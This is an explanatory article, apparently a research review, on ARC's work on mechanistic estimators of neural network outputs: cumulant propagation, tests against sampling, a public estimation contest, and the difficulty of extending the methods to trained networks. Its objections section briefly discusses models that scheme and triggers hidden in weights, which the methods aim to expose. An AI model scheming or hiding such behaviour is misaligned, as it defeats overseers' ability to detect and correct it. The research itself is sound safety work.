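If you have seen only the arguments in Π′, your best guess at what you would estimate after seeing the rest should be your current estimate. This copies the law of iterated expectations from probability theory. A stronger version also requires that the error in one estimate look uncorrelated with any other estimate made from the same arguments or fewer. If they were correlated, you could use the second estimate to correct the first.

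An estimator could cheat by checking whether the quantity it is given is one of its own estimates and, if so, printing the required answer. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

The researchers therefore tried a version that an outsider could check, called accuracy, which replaced the outer G with a real average. The errors had to average to zero over some chosen distribution of quantities. They studied accuracy for products of jointly Gaussian variables and for permanents, which are closely related to the sums that had produced negative squares in 2022. They ran into barriers with both, even with only a few simple arguments. They stopped using accuracy as the formal version of the principle and left open what should replace it.

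### Deduce, then simplify

Wu's thesis, finished in March 2025, is less ambitious and more practical. It sets aside the universal estimator and defines a class of specialised ones, called deduction-projection estimators, for layered calculations such as neural networks. These generalise covariance propagation. At each layer, they calculate exactly how the layer changes the current distribution, then replace the result with the closest member of some simple family of distributions. Only the replacements introduce error, which depends on the choice of family and the definition of "closest".

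In covariance propagation, the family is the Gaussians. Wu measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Mean propagation on a Boolean circuit fits the same pattern with a cruder family, in which the wires are independent and each has its own probability of being 1. The replacement step keeps each gate's probability and discards its dependence on its inputs. Wu notes that cumulant propagation beyond the second order has no such neat description, as Marcinkiewicz's theorem might lead you to expect.

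Wu works through covariance propagation for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. If the values in a layer have means μ and a table of covariances Σ, then multiplying by a matrix A and adding constants b gives means Aμ + b and covariances AΣAᵀ, with no approximation. For a Gaussian neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

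μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. Take a network that computes ReLU(z − 10) from a single input z. The formula puts its average at about 7 × 10⁻²⁵, which is correct. A sampler would get a nonzero output about once in 10²³ runs, and would otherwise conclude that the network always outputs 0.

Covariances are harder to propagate through a ReLU, because the calculation for two correlated neurons has no closed formula. You can compute it numerically for each pair, or apply the ReLU to one neuron at a time and approximate the result as a Gaussian after each step. The second method has simple formulas, because any other neuron equals a multiple of the one you are changing plus an independent remainder, but the errors from the extra approximations add up. Wu prefers the numerical method. He would have little objection even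 to random sampling here, since a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly.

Applying ReLU twice shows how large an error the Gaussian assumption can cause. Applying it once to a standard Gaussian gives a mean of 0.399 and a standard deviation of 0.584. Applying it again changes nothing, because no negative values remain. But a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation is negative about a quarter of the time, so the formula sets nonexistent negative values to zero and estimates the new mean as 0.485, over a fifth too high.

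### Tests on small networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for low probability estimation on tiny transformers with one to four layers. Transformers are the kind of network behind modern chatbots. Given a distribution of input texts and a target token (a word or piece of a word), each method had to estimate how often the model would rank that token as the most likely to come next.

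Activation extrapolation, one group of methods, is a simplified relative of deduction-projection. It fits a distribution to the model's activations and uses it to estimate the probability of the far tail, where the model produces the target output. You could similarly estimate the share of people taller than 2.2 metres by fitting a curve to the heights of a few thousand shorter people. The competing method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that favour the target more often than the original distribution would, then gives each draw less weight to compensate. If an input is drawn 1,000 times too often, each draw counts for a thousandth.

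Both approaches beat naive sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's methods, which seems fair, although the methods were much cruder than what ARC had in mind. Importance sampling also needs inputs that produce the behaviour or come close to it. If a model produces the behaviour only when given the factors of RSA-2048, the search has no near misses to guide it.

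Wu had more success with a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, updating an internal state. He wanted to train it for accuracy on a toy algorithmic task. The usual training method adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the score, but such a small change almost never alters any of the network's answers on a finite set of examples, so the measured accuracy doesn't show which direction is better. Developers normally minimise cross-entropy instead, a smoother score that penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability.

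Wu instead estimated accuracy over all possible inputs, which changes smoothly because a small change to the network moves the boundary between right and wrong answers only a little. In one version he computed this accuracy exactly, using Girard's formula for the area of a spherical triangle, and in another he approximated it with a mixture of Gaussians. These estimates were often better training targets than cross-entropy. Wu considered this the first compelling case of deductive estimators beating standard machine learning methods, though the network was small and the task artificial.

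### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the plan. ARC supported him in writing up his reasons, and Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the resulting essays. In his essay on finding explanations (Matolcsi 2025, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*), he put the chance of the full plan working at about zero and wrote that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

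The plan rests on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi found this doubtful but possible. He saw the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult case for the principle. It says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all uncorrelated. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC had looked for a simple reason and hadn't found one.

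Matolcsi worried more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and studying its weights won't reveal that cause. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for safety. He didn't know where to draw the line, and thought ARC was putting the question off.

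Leaving the choice to an automatic search doesn't obviously help. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering gravity before it found anything related to deception. One reply to the essay was that the same problem already arises in ordinary training. A network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive by reducing its prediction error, so a search with the right score for explanations might make the same choice. Matolcsi answered that training can succeed in that way and still produce a schemer, whereas ARC's search would have to expose the scheming reliably, even when that didn't simplify anything. Another ARC researcher first hoped to avoid the issue, then conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

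ARC was meanwhile studying small networks trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, where everything can in principle be explained. Matolcsi approved of this work but feared that it avoided his main questions. Even these small networks are hard to understand completely, and ARC's *AlgZoo* offers some with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases.

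### The matching sampling principle

By November 2025 ARC had a new aim, and progress toward it was much easier to measure. Averaging k random runs of a network takes k times as long as one run and gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by k. Neyman and colleagues conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always achieve an error at least as low in about the same time, if it is also given suitable advice about the network, roughly as long as the network's list of parameters. They called this the matching sampling principle.

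One reason to believe this is that if the gap between an estimate and the truth is too large to be chance, something in the circuit's structure must account for it, and the advice can include that information. Suppose mean propagation puts a circuit's average output at 0.5 and the truth is 0.49, a gap that ten thousand samples would reveal. The cause might be gates that share inputs. Or the circuit might have 100 input bits of which only 10 matter, and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case the advice can leave out the 49% and identify only the 10 bits, because the estimator can then try every setting.

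If the estimator has time for only 512 settings, it counts those and leaves the others at one half. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. This improvement is modest, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. The researchers expected much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure.

The principle as first stated allowed the advice to contain the answer, which the estimator could then copy. To prevent this, the researchers gave the network an extra input, the context, which the advice cannot depend on. The estimator has to find the network's average output for a randomly drawn context. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for the advice to include an answer for each, so useful advice has to describe how the network works. The researchers couldn't require accuracy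 for every context, because one of them might encode an arbitrary computer program that the advice doesn't explain.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole network or in any part of it. Another open question is how to find good advice. ARC wants to build it up alongside the network during training, and would accept a doubling of the training cost. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had earlier identified this search as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. It still looks that way. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable at less than even, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

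The change of aim also gave ARC a better answer to Matolcsi. In a 2026 comment on his essay, an ARC researcher wrote that an explanation no longer has to specify which details matter. Advice covers the structure, and the estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer. ARC now intends to treat nothing inside a purely computational system as a brute fact. For instance, it should be possible to estimate a chess program's chances after losing its queen from the program's workings, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would have to rely on observation only for facts about outside data. It has done little work on separating those facts from the rest, so Matolcsi's "Obama" problem is smaller but still there.

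The main benefit of the new standard was that it made failure easy to see. Researchers could give an estimator and a sampler the same computing time and compare their errors, or prove that one would be more accurate. The first problem they solved under this standard was estimating the chance that a random direction in space lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a random set. Their method adds the set's directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the answer so far, which is another example of calculating a step and then simplifying. For wide neural networks with random weights, they returned to cumulant propagation.

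## 2026: cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks

In May 2026, six ARC researchers presented a version of cumulant propagation that beats random sampling on wide neural networks with random weights. Wilson Wu (not the Wu who wrote the 2025 thesis), Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer, George Robinson, Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano describe it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

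The networks are MLPs with L hidden layers, n neurons in every layer and no biases. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialization for ReLU networks. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussians. Given a network's weights, the estimator must estimate the average of each output over this input distribution.

The weights stay fixed while the inputs vary. Most theory of wide random networks concerns a fixed input and varying weights. Averaging over the weights would make this problem trivial. Every answer would be 0, because the final layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive.

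Sampling is a strong baseline. For a fixed number of layers, one run takes time proportional to n², and a squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so the total time is about n²/ε².

### Passing cumulants through a layer

The user first chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. The method then performs two steps at each layer.

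Multiplying by the weights requires no approximation, as in the covariance propagation of the 2025 thesis. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern as covariances, with one more weight for each extra variable. The multiplication takes time proportional to n^(K+1).

The ReLU step is harder, since the 2022 rules covered only addition and multiplication. The researchers write the ReLU as a series of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and cutting off the series at a given degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree. Each neuron gets its own series, adjusted to its mean and variance. A formula then expresses the output cumulants as sums of products of the input cumulants, and the estimator drops the terms that require cumulants it doesn't track.

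Dropping the higher-order cumulants works because the network is wide. Each neuron adds up n randomly weighted contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian, and a Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second. The covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, and each further order reduces the typical size of a cumulant by another factor of √n. Tracking cumulants up to order K should therefore leave a squared error of about 1/n^K. As in 2022, no distribution except a Gaussian has cumulants that stop at a finite order, but here the dropped ones are small.

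### Two changes that made it work

That argument fails when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. The simplest example is a variance. If a ReLU neuron has a standard Gaussian input, the input's mean is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the input's standard deviation were 2, the average output would be about 0.798, so the input's mean alone isn't enough to determine the average output.

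For K = 1, the 2026 algorithm therefore tracks one extra number, the average variance across the layer. Multiplying it by the sum of a neuron's squared weights gives an estimate of the variance of that neuron's input. In the first layer of a wide network this is about 2, so the average ReLU output is about 0.564. The researchers also tested a version that leaves out the extra number and assumes every variance is 1. That version would estimate 0.399, which is 29% too low however wide the network is. (They call the K = 1 algorithm "mean propagation", although the 2022 method of that name tracked only means.)

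Every odd K needs a similar correction. For K = 3, the extra number is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all i and j, where Xᵢ is the value of neuron i. Fourth cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger than the others, and ignoring them would raise the error above order 1/n³. Even values of K don't need this correction because the next order is odd, so the neurons in its cumulants can't all appear an even number of times.

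The other change concerns the Hermite series. If two Gaussian neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

At width 256, c might be 1/16, which makes the first term alone 2% too low. But the variance of one output is its covariance with itself, so c = 1 at any width, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341.

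The researchers avoid the problem by using cumulants of powers of the outputs, which they call power cumulants. For the variance, they calculate the average of the squared ReLU output directly, which is easy because it involves only one variable. Here that average is 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, gives a variance of 0.341. The algorithm handles cubes and higher powers the same way.

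The researchers ran the algorithm with and without both changes on networks with four hidden layers. With the changes, its squared error fell roughly as 1/n^K once the networks were wide enough. Without them, the error stopped shrinking with width and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

### What the researchers proved

Their two theorems apply to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, for error targets that shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but they expect the proofs to extend to it. The first theorem shows that the basic algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling. The second shows that a "factorized" version takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

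The basic version loses its advantage because K has to be a whole number. For a target of exactly 1/n², K = 2 is enough and takes time n³, compared with n⁴ for sampling. A slightly stricter target requires K = 3, which also takes n⁴. The factorized version produces the same final estimates but stores the third cumulants in about n² numbers instead of n³, so K = 3 takes only n³.

These results ignore constant factors, which get worse with depth. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K, and their tests at width 256 roughly agree. For K = 4, doubling the number of layers would then multiply the squared error by 16, whereas a sampler's error doesn't grow with depth.

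### Results at width 256

The experiments counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was roughly 10 to 100. With eight, the algorithms started to lose to sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

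The algorithms did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the results worse. Their advantage over sampling was also smaller when measured by running time. They still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but often did worse than sampling on deeper ones, partly because the Python code spent most of its time on a small fraction of the arithmetic. The researchers expect better software to fix this.

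The researchers were especially interested in rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, they replaced the last set of ReLUs with thresholds that output 1 only when a neuron's input exceeds 3. The K = 3 algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities around 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to around 2 in 100 million. With 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing 0 once the probability is below 1 in 5,695.

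The best alternative used sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each threshold's input, then used the Hermite method for the last step. Calculating those cumulants from the weights was more accurate than sampling them. This is encouraging for low probability estimation, but the rare events came from ordinary random variation rather than from a trained trigger hidden in the weights.

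To test training with mechanistic estimates, the researchers taught a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. At each step they adjusted the small network to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. One possible reason is that mechanistic estimates have systematic errors that can build up over many steps, whereas sampling errors tend to average out. The theory also covers only random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random once training begins.

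### Earlier methods for networks

Much of this approach is older than the May 2026 paper, which acknowledges that Frey and Hinton gave formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of a ReLU output with a Gaussian input. Gast and Roth passed means and variances through networks in 2018, without tracking covariances between neurons. Fischer and colleagues explained in 2022 how to use Hermite expansions to propagate cumulants through an MLP, and trained small models that way on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Their implementation and error analysis focused on covariances. Wright and colleagues published the covariance series for ReLU networks in 2024.

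Kuang and Lin (2026) instead calculate the covariance of each pair of neurons exactly under the Gaussian assumption. ARC's analysis suggests that this would barely improve the results on wide random networks, where the first term of the series is already accurate. ARC extended the method to any order and worked out which cumulants must be included for the error to shrink with width.

### A contest on deeper networks

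ARC was very confident that others could improve its algorithms, particularly on deep networks, so it started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, described in its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants could use any method within a fixed FLOP budget, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The warm-up networks had 8 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 raised the number of layers to 32 and the total prizes to over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

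AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* describes three baselines: sampling, covariance propagation and mean propagation. It uses "mean propagation" in a third sense, for a method that tracks a separate variance for every neuron.

Sampling did best on the 32-layer networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), describes an entry that used 66,048 carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. Its mean squared error on 100 new networks was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The contestant reported that ARC's cumulant method could reach 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ with little compute, or 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with three times the entire compute budget.

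Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, investigated why covariance propagation did so badly. Given the correct means and covariances, a single layer had an error of only 1.16 × 10⁻⁶, but running the method through all 32 layers made the error 52 times larger. Resetting the means to their true values at every layer removed nearly all of the increase. Resetting only the covariances made the final error worse, because errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means. Henry fitted corrections to the errors accumulated over the whole calculation, which reduced the final error about eightfold, but his own sampling entry was still more accurate.

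Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, calculated that tracking all third cumulants would take between 1.4 and 3.4 times the budget. He instead used an approximation with learned corrections that needed less compute, but it also did worse than sampling.

For Phase 2 the organisers used networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), one of the entries, suggests that the change helped. It compares covariance propagation with an improved form of sampling on 100 of these networks, and reports that the sampler's mean squared error was 2.65 times that of covariance propagation, even though the sampler used more computation. A weighted average of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling reduced the error by another 25%, because the two methods' errors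 were almost unrelated. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training.

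The 2026 algorithm relies on every neuron combining many unrelated contributions. Training can produce weights that violate this condition, and an adversary could choose such weights. Suppose a neuron in the second layer copies one ReLU output from the first. Covariance propagation then makes the same error as with the double ReLU in the 2025 thesis, however many other neurons the layer has. With random weights, the second-layer neuron would instead combine n different ReLU outputs, and their weighted sum would be close to Gaussian.

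In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal. Tracking all cumulants of that order would take far too long, so ARC hopes that advice can identify the important ones, much as the lists of groups did in 2022.

Advice could also describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The estimator would then use the known structure and treat the remaining variation as random. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its weights. A short description of the original weights might then do little to explain the scrambled values that the rest of the network uses. Neyman and colleagues reported some progress on trained two-layer MLPs in 2025, but there is still no general method for trained networks.

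For random networks, nobody knows whether mechanistic methods can match sampling when depth grows with width, or when width stays fixed and the error target keeps shrinking. The current algorithm also needs a formula for the input distribution, but developers who work with text or photographs usually have only examples.

### Can mechanistic estimators always do better?

The matching sampling principle requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling. ARC researchers spent about six months on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better. If a sampler's squared error after k runs is V/k, the sum of its errors over all k is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could keep this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. That would have given ARC a precise condition to search for instead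 of the informal word "mechanistic".

The conjecture is very likely false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, published on 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found in a collaboration with ARC. They verified it in Lean, a proof-checking program. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that uses the number of times an estimator looks up values of a random function in place of computing time. Extending the disproof to ordinary computing time may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute.

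The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and the researchers considered it only slight evidence against the principle. The stronger condition was an imperfect test anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often satisfy it without being mechanistic. The researchers spent about a person-year on the project and called this a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

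They had still found the speedup in several special cases. One is calculating the covariance of the output after a series of linear operations, even when an adversary chooses the operations. This is close to the linear circuit problem from 2022, but that problem was also about whether an estimator could calculate some of the covariances and fill in the others without producing a negative variance. A logarithmic advantage over sampling doesn't show whether that is possible.

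ARC's work on permanents also differs from the 2022 problem, which allowed any positive semidefinite matrix, including one whose known terms give a misleading total. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops methods that compete with sampling on the permanents of random matrices and on counting the solutions of random logic formulas. None of these matrices or formulas is learned or chosen by an adversary.
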